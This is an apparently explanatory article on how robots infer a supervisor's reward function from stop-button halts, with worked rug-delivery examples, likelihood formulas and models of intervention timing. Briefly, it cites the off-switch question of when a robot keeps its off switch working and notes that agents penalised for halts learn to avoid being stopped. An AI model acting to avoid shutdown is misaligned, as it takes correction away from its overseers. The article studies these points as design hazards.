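# Learning reward functions from human halt signals, and the biases in that feedback

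## What an agent can learn from being stopped

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants an automated system to do from the person's behaviour, which may be a full demonstration of the task or just the press of a stop button. For example, suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a building, and its shortest route crosses a rug. Just before the robot rolls onto the rug, the person watching presses the button and the robot stops. We call this person the supervisor and the press a halt. A halt stops the agent without showing it what to do instead.

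A halt carries information because the supervisor could have let the robot carry on. Unless she pressed the button by accident, stopping seemed better to her than what was coming. But the halt does not identify what was wrong. The rug may be an antique, the wheels may be muddy, or someone may have been about to step out from behind a door. The halt also doesn't show how bad the outcome would have been, since the robot receives the same signal whether the press saves an heirloom or five minutes of vacuuming. Nor does it indicate what the robot should have done instead, such as going round or waiting. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) makes the same point about stops in general, and adds that stops are widespread in practice, for instance as safety stops in robotics, yet researchers have paid little attention to learning from them.

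The idea goes back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which asked when a robot has reason to leave its off switch working. In its model, the person's decision to press the switch depends on what the robot's plan is worth to her, unlike a lightning strike, which would shut the robot down whatever it was doing. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) spelled out how to learn a reward from being switched off, which they said earlier work had not done.

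### Rewards, beliefs and imperfect choices

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where the rug is, and whether the parcel is on board. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving forward or waiting. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions. A reward function r gives each step, or a whole trajectory, a number for how much the supervisor values it, and r(ξ) is the total for ξ.

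Researchers often build the reward function as a weighted sum of features. Jeon and colleagues use a grid floor with a rug and score trajectories on three features: going onto the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Learning the reward function then means learning three weights.

Writing down a reward function's weights by hand is difficult. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to decide in advance how to weigh distance to other cars against the speed limit and against arriving at all. Few people could state those trade-offs, though many could show how they drive. Weights that work in one environment can also fail in another. In a simulated case study, Jeon and colleagues chose weights for a robot arm that gave acceptable motion in two training environments. Many other reward functions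 fitted that motion, but some of them sent the arm too close to a person in two new environments.

The same paper acknowledges that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, inference may leave the robot with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

The usual machinery for the inference is Bayesian. The robot keeps a list of candidate reward functions with a probability for each. The probabilities before the supervisor does anything are the prior, P(r). The likelihood, P(c | r), is the probability that the supervisor would do c if r were what she valued. The probabilities after the robot has seen c are the posterior:

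P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates r′. A candidate gains probability when it made the observed behaviour more likely than its rivals did on average. If every candidate made the behaviour equally likely, the posterior equals the prior and the robot has learned nothing. Lightning is such a case.

What the agent learns then depends on the likelihood, which is a model of the supervisor. Jeon and colleagues build it from a choice set C, the options the supervisor is assumed to have chosen among, and a grounding ψ, a rule that maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories and a button press is not a trajectory. For a halt, the choice set consists of pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing stands for the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is for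 the rest of the time, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete.

A flawless supervisor would always pick the option with the higher reward. Real ones do not, so the standard model lets her choose imperfectly:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

with the sum over every option c′ in the choice set. This is the Boltzmann-rational model: the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward times β. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the supervisor picks the better option. Suppose she has two options whose rewards differ by 1. With β at 0 she picks the better one half the time, which is no better than a coin. With β at 1 she picks it about 73% of the time, and with β at 5 more than 99%. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones: at β = 1 she gets a difference of 1 wrong in 27% of cases and a difference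 of 3 in about 5%.

The value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Papers also define β differently. Later papers multiply rewards by β, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by it, so in their paper 0 means a perfectly rational person and infinity means one who chooses at random.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best. Suppose we know only that a supervisor's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern has the greatest entropy, and in that sense adds no further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This is a decent reason to adopt the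 rule when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people err this way. If a supervisor is known to err consistently in one direction, for example by expecting accidents too seldom, we know more than the derivation assumes.

The formula is still commonly used. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models emergency stops, corrections and comparisons all as choices between trajectories, with a parameter β.

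### Halts, takeovers, pushes and scores

Papers on learning from people often group halts with other kinds of feedback. Baur and colleagues introduce corrections and emergency stops together as "interventions", although their model then treats stops separately. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "corrective feedback" both for pushing a robot into position and for specifying a better action. In all these cases a person is unhappy with a robot, but each case provides different evidence, and a learner that treats them alike will draw conclusions from a halt that it doesn't support.

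In a takeover, the supervisor stops the agent and then acts in its place. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) splits this into a rule for when the person steps in and a policy for what the person does next. A halt shows only when the person steps in. The corrective actions in a takeover add information, but its quality is uneven. The study had 8 people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and judged their corrective actions against a separately trained reference policy. By that measure, the actions were worse than both the reference policy's and the demonstrations people gave. Often the supervisor was pursuing another workable plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. A learner that copies the takeover as if it were expert instruction therefore picks up the supervisor's poor actions and alternative plans along with the signal that something was wrong.

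What a robot can learn from a takeover also depends on the takeover's purpose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a protective withdrawal, in which the operator pulls the robot out of trouble, from a demonstration of how to recover and finish the task. It recommends recording autonomous, human-controlled and resumed stretches separately, along with what triggered the intervention. In the rug case, for example, if the supervisor drags the robot backwards away from the rug, the robot should not infer that parcels belong at the other end of the corridor.

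A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that changes the robot's motion while the task goes on. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee down to a table. The person sitting there thinks the mug is too high and pushes it lower. Most controllers treat such a push as a disturbance, so the arm yields and then returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence of what the person wants, so the arm carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip. Unlike a halt, a push has a direction, but it can also mislead the robot in more ways. Someone who pushes a jointed arm downwards will probably tilt the mug a little as well, and a robot that takes every part of the push as deliberate may learn that the person likes tilted mugs. Losey and colleagues address this by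 updating only the one feature that best matches the push.

Numerical praise and blame is feedback that a person gives on a scale after the agent has acted. It seems the most direct signal, because a reward function also consists of numbers. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people score actions as a reward function would. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, scoring every step from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog behaved passably, avoiding the green squares by a needlessly long route. The first step of that round was identical for everyone, but its average score was 9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who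 had watched a passable dog, and −10.8 from those who had watched a good dog.

So the trainer praised or scolded the same step depending on what they had come to expect. Learning methods account for this to different degrees. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, contrasts TAMER with COACH. In TAMER, the agent predicts the trainer's scores and picks the action with the highest prediction. COACH treats a score as a judgement of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

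In theory, a halt avoids this problem because the model treats the halt as a comparison between the robot's course and a fixed alternative, standing still, so expectations play no part. The virtual dog example is a reason not to assume that supervisors actually decide this way.

What a robot can learn from a halt also depends on which other signals the supervisor could have sent. Milli suggests that people use the off switch when disaster is close and a correction when the robot is merely doing the job wrong. If so, a halt from a supervisor who could have steered with a joystick points to a more serious problem than a halt from one who had only a button. The robot has to know about the joystick to draw that conclusion. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes the general danger that a robot will learn the wrong objective from a person's actions if it misjudges which options the person had.

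### Evidence or penalty

An agent's designer can use a halt in two different ways. The first is as evidence about the reward function, as described so far. The robot learns that crossing the rug has low value, and the halt is only how it found out. A robot that has learned this way has reason to go round the next rug even when nobody is watching. Jeon and colleagues write that a robot that someone switches off in a panic should infer that whatever it was about to do has "a tragically low reward". That strong inference depends on the panic, which a bare button press does not record and the two-option model does not represent.

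The other use of a halt is as a penalty. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that gives the agent a negative reward when an intervention starts and then trains it by ordinary reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error towards a higher total reward. The designer needs no list of candidate reward functions, and the method does not assume that the person's corrective actions are close to the best available. But the agent learns to avoid being stopped, which matches what the supervisor wants only if she stops the right things. *Physical AI* cautions that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures go up.

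### The robot at the edge of the rug

The calculations use a small version of the delivery case. The robot is carrying the parcel and is one step from the rug. It can cross and deliver, or stand still. It does not know how much the supervisor minds the crossing, and it considers two hypotheses, "severe" and "mild".

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of crossing the rug | 5 | 1 |
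| Worth of the delivery | 3 | 3 |
| Worth of standing still | 0 | 0 |

The supervisor knows which hypothesis is true and can either halt the robot or stay silent. Silence means a stretch of behaviour that she could have halted but did not. Under "severe", the crossing does more harm than the delivery is worth, so a flawless supervisor would press the button. She would let the robot pass under "mild", because the delivery is worth the wear on the rug. The rationality coefficient β is 1, so the actual supervisor usually makes the better choice but occasionally makes the worse one.

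The example is deliberately simplified. The robot cannot go around the rug, and the supervisor sees the robot in time. More importantly, both of the robot's hypotheses are about the rug. It has none about muddy wheels or a person behind the door, so it will attribute the stop to the rug even if the supervisor pressed the button for another reason.

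## Turning a halt into a likelihood and updating on it

To update on a halt, the robot needs the halt likelihood, which is the probability of a press under each candidate reward function. Jeon and colleagues get it by putting the two options, pressing and doing nothing, into the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the robot's plan, ξ_plan, runs for T steps and the supervisor presses the button after step t. Write ξ_halt for the trajectory in which the robot stops there and waits out the remaining T − t steps. Then

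P(halt | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_halt)) / [exp(β · r(ξ_halt)) + exp(β · r(ξ_plan))].

Both trajectories contain the same first t steps, so the reward from those steps cancels. Write G for the reward still to come if the robot carries on, and S for the reward of standing still over the same stretch of time. Then

P(halt | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (G − S))).

In this formula, only future events affect the likelihood of a halt. If the robot broke a vase a minute ago and the supervisor stops it out of annoyance, the broken vase is part of both trajectories, so the robot will attribute the stop to whatever it was about to do next. Baur and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the chance of a stop rises with the mistakes the robot has already made.

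When a robot's plan could have more than one outcome, Jeon and colleagues replace the plan's reward with its average over the possible outcomes. Suppose crossing a room is worth 2 if all goes well, but there is a 10% chance of an accident worth −30. The average is −1.2, so a supervisor with β = 1 will halt the robot about 77% of the time, even though nine crossings in ten would have been fine. The robot should treat such a halt as evidence of a risk and shouldn't conclude that an accident was about to happen.

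As β grows, the probability of a halt goes to 1 when S is larger than G and to 0 when it is smaller. For a flawless supervisor, then, a halt amounts to an inequality:

r(ξ_halt) ≥ r(ξ_plan).

When β is infinite, a halt implies that the halted trajectory has at least as much reward as the planned one, and the robot deletes every candidate reward function that violates this condition. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the condition becomes w · (Φ(ξ_halt) − Φ(ξ_plan)) ≥ 0, where w is the list of weights and Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory. Larian and colleagues work with halts in this form. Each halt divides the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin, and the robot discards one side. This is convenient for proofs, but if the supervisor presses the button by accident, the robot may delete the true reward function, and no later evidence can restore a candidate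 whose probability is zero. With a finite β, the accidental halt would only lower that candidate's probability, and later evidence could raise it again.

### One halt at the edge of the rug

In the delivery example, carrying on is worth 3 − 5 = −2 under "severe" and 3 − 1 = +2 under "mild". Standing still is worth 0. With β = 1, the supervisor halts the robot with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 under "severe" and 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119 under "mild". The robot began with a probability of 0.5 for each, so after a halt

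P(severe | halt) = (0.881 × 0.5) / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.881.

Silence has the complementary probabilities, 0.119 under "severe" and 0.881 under "mild", so it lowers the robot's belief in "severe" from 0.5 to 0.119. The posterior equals the likelihood here only because the prior is even and the likelihoods under the two hypotheses sum to 1.

Before any signal, crossing is worth 0 on average, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to standing still. After a halt, the average becomes 0.881 × (−2) + 0.119 × 2, or about −1.5, and after silence it becomes about +1.5.

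Longer runs of signals are easier to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "severe" divided by the probability of "mild". Even odds give 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a ratio of likelihoods, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. A halt adds ln(0.881/0.119) = 2 and a silence subtracts 2. For other values of β, the step in this example is 2β. The table shows the robot's belief in "severe" after several runs of signals, assuming each signal counts separately.

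| Signals | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One silence | 0.119 | 0.401 |
| One halt and one silence | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One halt | 0.881 | 0.599 |
| Two halts | 0.982 | 0.690 |
| Three halts | 0.998 | 0.769 |

A robot learns more slowly from an erratic supervisor. At β = 0.2 each halt moves the log-odds by only 0.4, so it takes five halts to match one at β = 1. If "severe" is true, the supervisor also halts less often, 60% of the time instead of 88%, and each silence lowers the log-odds. Together, these effects reduce the average gain per signal from 1.52 to 0.08, which makes learning roughly nineteen times slower.

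A halt also can't greatly raise the robot's belief in the worst hypotheses. Suppose the robot considers a third hypothesis, "catastrophic", under which carrying on is worth −20. If that were true, the supervisor would halt it practically every time. But she would halt it 88% of the time under "severe", so a halt favours "catastrophic" over "severe" by a factor of only 1.14. A robot that thought catastrophe unlikely before the halt will still think so afterwards.

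By contrast, a single silence favours "severe" over "catastrophic" by more than fifty million to one, because under "catastrophic" the supervisor would stay silent only about twice in a billion crossings. That ratio is reliable only if the supervisor was watching and would make a grave mistake far more rarely than a small one. I wouldn't let a robot rely on either assumption in a real building.

### Choosing the moment to stop

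In the model of Jeon and colleagues the supervisor faces a yes-or-no question at one moment. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give her a longer menu. They assume that she can see the robot's whole planned trajectory and picks the point at which it should end. Her choice set is every stopping time from 0 to T, and each option stands for the part of the trajectory up to that time. The probability that she picks t is

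P(t | r) = exp(β · r(ξ₀:t)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ₀:k)),

with the sum over all stopping times k from 0 to T. Here ξ₀:t is the trajectory cut off at t, and letting the robot finish is simply the choice t = T.

A perfect supervisor would halt the robot when its running total of reward is highest. A halt at time t therefore implies that no stretch starting at t has a positive total, or she would have let the robot continue, and that no stretch ending at t has a negative total, or she would have stopped it sooner. In this model, the robot learns from a halt that what it did beforehand was worth doing.

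The extra options barely change the inference from a halt at the edge of the rug. Suppose the robot takes the whole penalty for crossing as it rolls onto the rug and earns the delivery reward at the end. The supervisor can stop it at the edge, on the rug or after the delivery. The running totals at those points are 0, −5 and −2 under "severe", and 0, −1 and +2 under "mild". With β = 1, a halt at the edge raises the probability of "severe" to 0.885, compared with 0.881 without the extra options.

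A halt on the rug lowers the robot's belief in "severe" to 0.12, because the supervisor does this with probability 0.006 under "severe" and 0.042 under "mild". This is sound given the assumptions, since someone who cared about the rug and had seen the plan would have stopped the robot before it got there. In the two-option model, the same halt doesn't change the robot's belief, because the damage is already done and the remaining delivery is worth 3 under either hypothesis. An onlooker would probably say that the supervisor cares about the rug but was slow to react. Neither formula allows for that, because neither includes a delay between deciding to halt the robot and pressing the button.

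### What happens after the button

The two models also make different assumptions about the time after a halt. In the stopping-time model, the odds of stopping at t rather than letting the robot finish are exp(−β · G). In the two-option model, they are exp(β · (S − G)). The two models agree if S, the value of standing still, is zero.

Adding a constant c to any candidate reward function at every step shows the difference. In the two-option model, ξ_halt and ξ_plan both have T steps, so both totals go up by cT. The factor exp(βcT) then appears in every term of the fraction and cancels, so the halt likelihood doesn't depend on c.

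In the stopping-time model the options have different lengths. The total for stopping at t goes up by ct, and the total for stopping at some other time k goes up by ck. The odds of k against t are therefore multiplied by

exp(βc · (k − t)),

which doesn't cancel. A positive c makes later stops more likely and a negative c makes earlier ones more likely. Read in reverse, an early halt is evidence for candidates in which every step costs something.

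Suppose the robot has four steps to go from the edge of the rug, and the reward for each step increases by 0.5. For simplicity, suppose it can stop only at the edge or at the end. Carrying on is now worth 0 under "severe" and 4 under "mild", while stopping is still worth 0. The supervisor halts with probability 0.5 under "severe" and 0.018 under "mild". A halt now raises the belief in "severe" to 0.965, while silence lowers it only to 0.337. If the robot instead counts standing still as four more steps that each earn the extra 0.5, the values return to 0.881 and 0.119.

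Such constants occur in practice. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give their simulated robot a "stay-alive cost" for each time step, whose size the robot has to learn. Halts carry information about that size if the cost ends when the robot is halted, but not if it continues afterward.

The constant doesn't affect the robot's behaviour when every run has the same length, but it can reverse that behaviour when the robot can finish early. A robot that loses a point per step hurries to the goal, while one that gains a point per step has reason to delay. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for comparisons in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If people judge trajectories by their total reward, and trajectories can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons may not identify a reward function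 that leads to the right behaviour.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one way to handle tasks of varying length, which is to assume that after a run ends, the agent stays forever in a final state that earns 0 reward. For halts, this sets the zero point of the reward scale, so a positive reward means "better than being switched off". The stopping-time model makes the same assumption implicitly.

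Zero is not always a sensible value for a stopped robot, though. A delivery robot that stands in a fire exit does harm for as long as it stands there. But the alternative, in which the robot keeps collecting the reward of wherever it stopped, can produce absurd conclusions. Suppose the rug costs w for every step the robot spends on it, instead of a single charge for crossing. The supervisor halts the robot when it is already on the rug with ten steps left in the run. If it had carried on, it would have spent two more of those steps on the rug and then made the delivery, worth 3. Standing still means ten more steps on the rug. For a flawless supervisor the halt implies

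−10w ≥ 3 − 2w,

so w is at most −0.375, and the robot concludes that she *likes* having it on the rug. If nothing counts after the halt, the inequality is 0 ≥ 3 − 2w, so w is at least 1.5 and the rug is costly. The press is the same in both cases and the robot draws opposite lessons from it. In an actual building the supervisor would presumably walk over and pick the robot up, so the best grounding would be a trajectory in which the robot leaves the rug shortly after the halt.

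Larian and colleagues use two versions. They define the halt likelihood with a robot that stays in place after the halt, but in a later proof they compare the full trajectory with only the part before the halt, leaving out the waiting. They prove that a halt constrains the weights only in directions spanned by the features along that one trajectory. For example, if the robot's route passes only a rug and a doorway, a halt gives it no direct information about how the supervisor feels about glass tables. The result also holds when the waiting is included, provided that standing still has no feature of its own.

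### Adding up several signals

In the table above, each signal counted as separate evidence. Jeon and colleagues give the general rule that the robot multiplies the signals' likelihoods if the signals are conditionally independent given the reward function. Conditional independence means that one signal would not help predict the next for someone who already knew what the supervisor valued. The signals may be of different kinds, each with its own choice set and its own β. For example, the supervisor might later compare a recording of the crossing with one of the robot standing still. She has time to think, so the robot might assume β = 2 for that answer. If she prefers standing still, the log-odds rise by 4, in addition to the 2 from the halt.

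Baur and colleagues use the same product to combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. The likelihoods determine how much weight a halt gets relative to a demonstration, so nobody has to set it by hand, but the weights are only right if the likelihoods are. Ghosal and colleagues show that the higher the β a robot assumes, the more confident its posterior becomes, whether or not the supervisor is reliable enough to justify that confidence. Suppose the supervisor's β is 0.2 but the robot assumes 1. Under "mild" she will still halt it 40% of the time, and the first such halt will move the robot's posterior to 0.881 when the evidence supports only 0.599.

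Multiplying likelihoods also goes wrong when several halts share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the floor beyond the rug is wet today, and that this chance is the same under "severe" and "mild". If the floor is wet, the supervisor halts the robot on every approach, regardless of how much she minds about the rug. If it is dry, she follows the usual formula. The robot's belief in "severe" is then 0.754 after one halt, 0.795 after two, and 0.788 after three. The third halt lowers it slightly because even a supervisor who minds about the rug would sometimes let the robot through on a dry day, so an unbroken run of halts begins to suggest a wet floor. A robot that multiplied the original likelihoods would be at 0.998 after three halts.

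The robot could avoid this by including the wet floor among its hypotheses and assuming that the floor stays wet all day. That only works for causes that someone has thought of. A cruder precaution is to give less weight to each halt when several come from the same afternoon, although it isn't obvious how much less.

Silences are even easier to overcount. A robot that checks the button ten times a second could record ten silences in the last second before the rug and subtract 20 from the log-odds. The supervisor probably made at most one decision in that time. The stopping-time model avoids this error because it treats the whole run as a single choice among stopping times.

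The supervisor may also have been absent. If the robot crosses the rug twenty times at night while she is away at home, she would have stayed silent under either hypothesis, so the robot should not update. A robot that counts those crossings as silences subtracts 40 from the log-odds, and it would then take twenty halts to get back to even odds. A milder form of the problem arises when she is present but doesn't know the robot's plan. If she expects it to turn left before the rug, her silence is approval of the left turn.

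Freedman and colleagues use the term choice set misspecification for cases in which the robot is wrong about the options the supervisor had. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more. They tested the effects in simulated grid worlds containing lava, giving the simulated person one set of possible demonstrations and letting the robot assume another. They sorted the mismatches into five classes. In every class the median loss in the robot's performance was zero, because the error in its belief was usually too small to change its plan. But the average loss varied considerably between classes, and the worst class produced some very large losses. In that class the two sets only partly overlapped, and the best demonstration was one that the robot wrongly thought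 the person could have given.

In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which touched lava. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it ended up with a badly wrong belief about the reward.

Freedman and colleagues studied demonstrations, not halts, so their figures don't apply here, but their reasoning about the extreme case does. They point out that a robot can update towards the opposite of the truth if it assumes that the person chose her feedback from a set of options in which it was the worst. With a halt button, the only options are to halt the robot or stay silent. If the supervisor minds about the rug but is out of the room, her silence is the worse of the two, and a robot that thinks she is watching will learn that the rug doesn't matter.

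### Halting when a correction was possible

So far, we have assumed that the supervisor can give feedback only by pressing a halt button. Jeon and colleagues argue that multiplying the likelihoods of different types of feedback is reasonable when a designer controls which type the supervisor gives, for instance by asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later. It is less reasonable when the supervisor can choose among several types, because her choice, which they call the "meta-choice", is also evidence.

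They model it as a decision in two stages. The supervisor first picks a type of feedback and then picks an option within that type. The probability that she picks type i is

P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r)),

where the sum runs over the available types. Vᵢ(r) is the average reward of the trajectories she would bring about with type i, and it takes into account that she may choose badly within it. The new coefficient β₀ measures how well she picks the type, separately from how well she uses it. Someone may know perfectly well that steering is the right thing to do and still be clumsy with a joystick. To get the probability of a halt, the robot multiplies the probability that she reaches for the button by the probability that she then presses it.

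A variation on the rug example shows how much this can matter. The robot now knows that crossing the rug is worth −2. The detour round the rug may be fine (+2) or just as bad (−2), perhaps because someone is asleep in that part of the room, and the robot initially gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If the supervisor has only a button, she halts the robot with probability 0.881 either way, so the robot learns nothing about the detour.

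Now suppose she also has a joystick that can send the robot on the detour. The button is worth 0.881 × 0 + 0.119 × (−2), or about −0.24, whether the detour is fine or bad. The joystick is worth +2 if the detour is fine and −2 if it is bad. With β₀ = 1, she chooses the button with probability 0.10 if the detour is fine and 0.85 if it is bad. After a halt, the robot's belief that the detour is bad rises from 0.5 to about 0.90, almost entirely because she didn't use the joystick.

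Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where the simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so switching off was the better choice. A robot that used the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad than one that used only the halt. In the other layout, a correction was better, and the robot inferred from the person's decision not to switch it off that reaching the goal was important. In held-out test environments, the robots that used the meta-choice lost less reward, and their advantage grew with β₀.

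The simulated people in this experiment chose between feedback types according to the formula, so the result measures what a robot could gain if people chose that way, not whether they do. Jeon and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot assumes the wrong β₀. If the person took some account of which type was better, the robot's beliefs stayed close to what they should have been even when its β₀ was wrong. If the person picked the type at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative did considerably worse. They recommend dropping the assumption that the choice is informative for people who turn out to be poor at choosing between types. In the detour example, a supervisor who has forgotten about the joystick will lead the robot to assign a probability of 0.90 without any evidence.

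Effort is another reason for caution. Steering a robot round a room takes more time, attention and skill than pressing a button. The formula scores each type of feedback only by what the robot ends up doing, though Jeon and colleagues note that it could include the person's effort. Without that term, a robot stopped by a tired supervisor will treat her reluctance to pick up the joystick as information about the detour.

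## Modelling when people stop an agent

The halt likelihoods so far treat a press as a choice between outcomes, without modelling what prompts it. One supervisor might press the button at the first wrong turn, while another who wants the same thing might wait until the robot has wandered about for a minute. A robot needs a model of the trigger to learn from the timing of these halts, and researchers have used at least four. All four come from studies of takeovers, where the supervisor can steer after stopping the robot, so they need some adjustment to fit halts alone.

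The models use two quantities. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the robot can expect from s onwards if it behaves well. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in s and behaves well afterwards. Both depend on the reward function, so a robot that is still learning what the supervisor wants has to compute them for each candidate reward function.

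### Bad actions and the effort of intervening

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, simulate supervisors with a simple rule. The supervisor has an action a_h in mind, the robot is taking action a_r, and she steps in with high probability, such as 0.95, when

Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_r) > δ.

The threshold δ is the shortfall she will tolerate. Luo and colleagues allow for her to judge the agent's actions well but choose poor actions herself, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

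Under this rule, apart from occasional random errors, an intervention implies that the robot's action fell short of the supervisor's alternative by more than δ, but not that the action was bad. Suppose crossing the rug is worth 2, going round it is worth 4, and δ is 1. The supervisor steers the robot round. A robot that applied the two-option formula to that intervention would wrongly conclude that crossing was probably worth less than standing still. If she had only a stop button, pressing it would get her 0 instead of 2, so she would press it only if she expected to send the robot off again by the better route.

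If the supervisor can only halt the robot at the edge of the rug, the alternative to crossing is standing still. Crossing scores 2 lower than standing still under "severe" and 2 higher under "mild", so a supervisor with δ = 1 will usually halt the robot under "severe" and seldom under "mild". If δ is 3, the rule predicts that she won't halt the robot under either hypothesis, so the robot learns nothing when she doesn't.

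Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add the supervisor's expectations and her effort. They ask the reader to picture a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. Most people would step in, because they predict that the robot will knock the jar off. If the jar were plastic, fewer would bother. In their model, a supervisor with action a_h in mind intervenes with probability

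Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Here E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions she thinks the robot might take, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 at zero. The full model also averages over the actions she might have in mind, drawn from a Boltzmann rule. She responds to a prediction because she can't inspect each of the robot's actions before it happens.

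The rug example illustrates these two additions. The supervisor again has only a button, so a_h is standing still. The robot starts from even odds.

| Supervisor | Belief in "severe" after a halt | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the crossing, c = 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.063 |
| Expects the crossing, c = 2 | above 0.999 | 0.333 |
| Gives the crossing a 10% chance, c = 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.449 |

When the button is hard to reach, a halt becomes stronger evidence and silence becomes weaker, because she might stay silent even if she minded. If she doesn't expect the robot to cross, her silence is worth very little. (The first row is more extreme than the 0.881 of the two-option model mainly because Φ is steeper than the logistic curve.)

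A robot that learns with this model has to estimate the supervisor's mental model of it as well as her preferences. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained one neural network for each. They tested the intervention model with ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants first watched three attempts to learn roughly what the robot could do, then took over whenever they liked, which was about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds to classify interventions directly.

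Korkmaz and Bıyık set the parameter c separately for each task, from 3 to 150, and in the simulations they adjusted it to keep the rate of intervention below 30%. It therefore reflects the scale of the values as well as any real effort. They also acknowledge that their model assumes the supervisor has an accurate picture of the robot and considers only its current state, and that both assumptions could fail with real people. For example, someone may well watch a robot get into difficulty and wait to see whether it can get out.

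### Accumulated costs and stalled progress

The other two models look back over the recent past. In Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, every step has a cost in the supervisor's mind, and she intervenes when the total over a window of recent steps passes a threshold α:

cost(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + cost(s_t, a_t) > α.

With w = 30, a takeover at step 35 reflects everything since step 5. One grave error can push the total cost above α, and so can a run of small ones. The robot learns from a halt that the window's total cost was too high, but it can't yet tell which step was to blame. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, the robot learns that the total stayed under α, though it may still have made many minor errors. As with β, the scale is arbitrary, because the supervisor would halt the robot at the same moments if every cost and every threshold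 doubled.

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a rule based on progress. The supervisor intervenes with a higher probability when

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ,

that is, when the robot's position has improved by less than δ over the last k steps, and with a lower probability otherwise. Here, a halt is evidence about what the supervisor counts as progress. Suppose the parcel is for either the mailroom or the reception desk, in opposite directions, and the robot has just rolled nine steps towards the mailroom when she stops it. If she stops a robot that is losing ground with probability 0.6 and any other robot with probability 0.1, the halt raises the robot's belief in "reception" from 0.5 to 0.86. But if the robot's wheels have been spinning on the spot, it has made no progress towards either place. Both hypotheses predict the halt equally well, and the robot learns nothing about the destination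 from it.

The four triggers disagree about quite ordinary situations.

| Situation | Action shortfall | Effort and expectation | Accumulated cost | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a faultless run, the robot is about to cross a treasured rug | Halt | Halt, if she expects the crossing | Halt once it is on the rug | No halt |
| The robot scrapes the skirting board lightly at every step | No halt | No halt | Halt | No halt |
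| The robot shuffles back and forth in front of a closed door | No halt | No halt | Halt, if wasted steps cost enough | Halt |

The "no halt" for stalled progress in the first row follows from the formula, which compares the robot's prospects at two moments and ignores any harm done in between. A robot that ruins a rug on its way to the right door therefore counts as making progress. Ignoring harm didn't matter in the experiments of Teegavarapu and colleagues, where the only reward came from completing the task, but it would matter for a supervisor who uses the button mainly to prevent damage.

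### What people did with a robot arm

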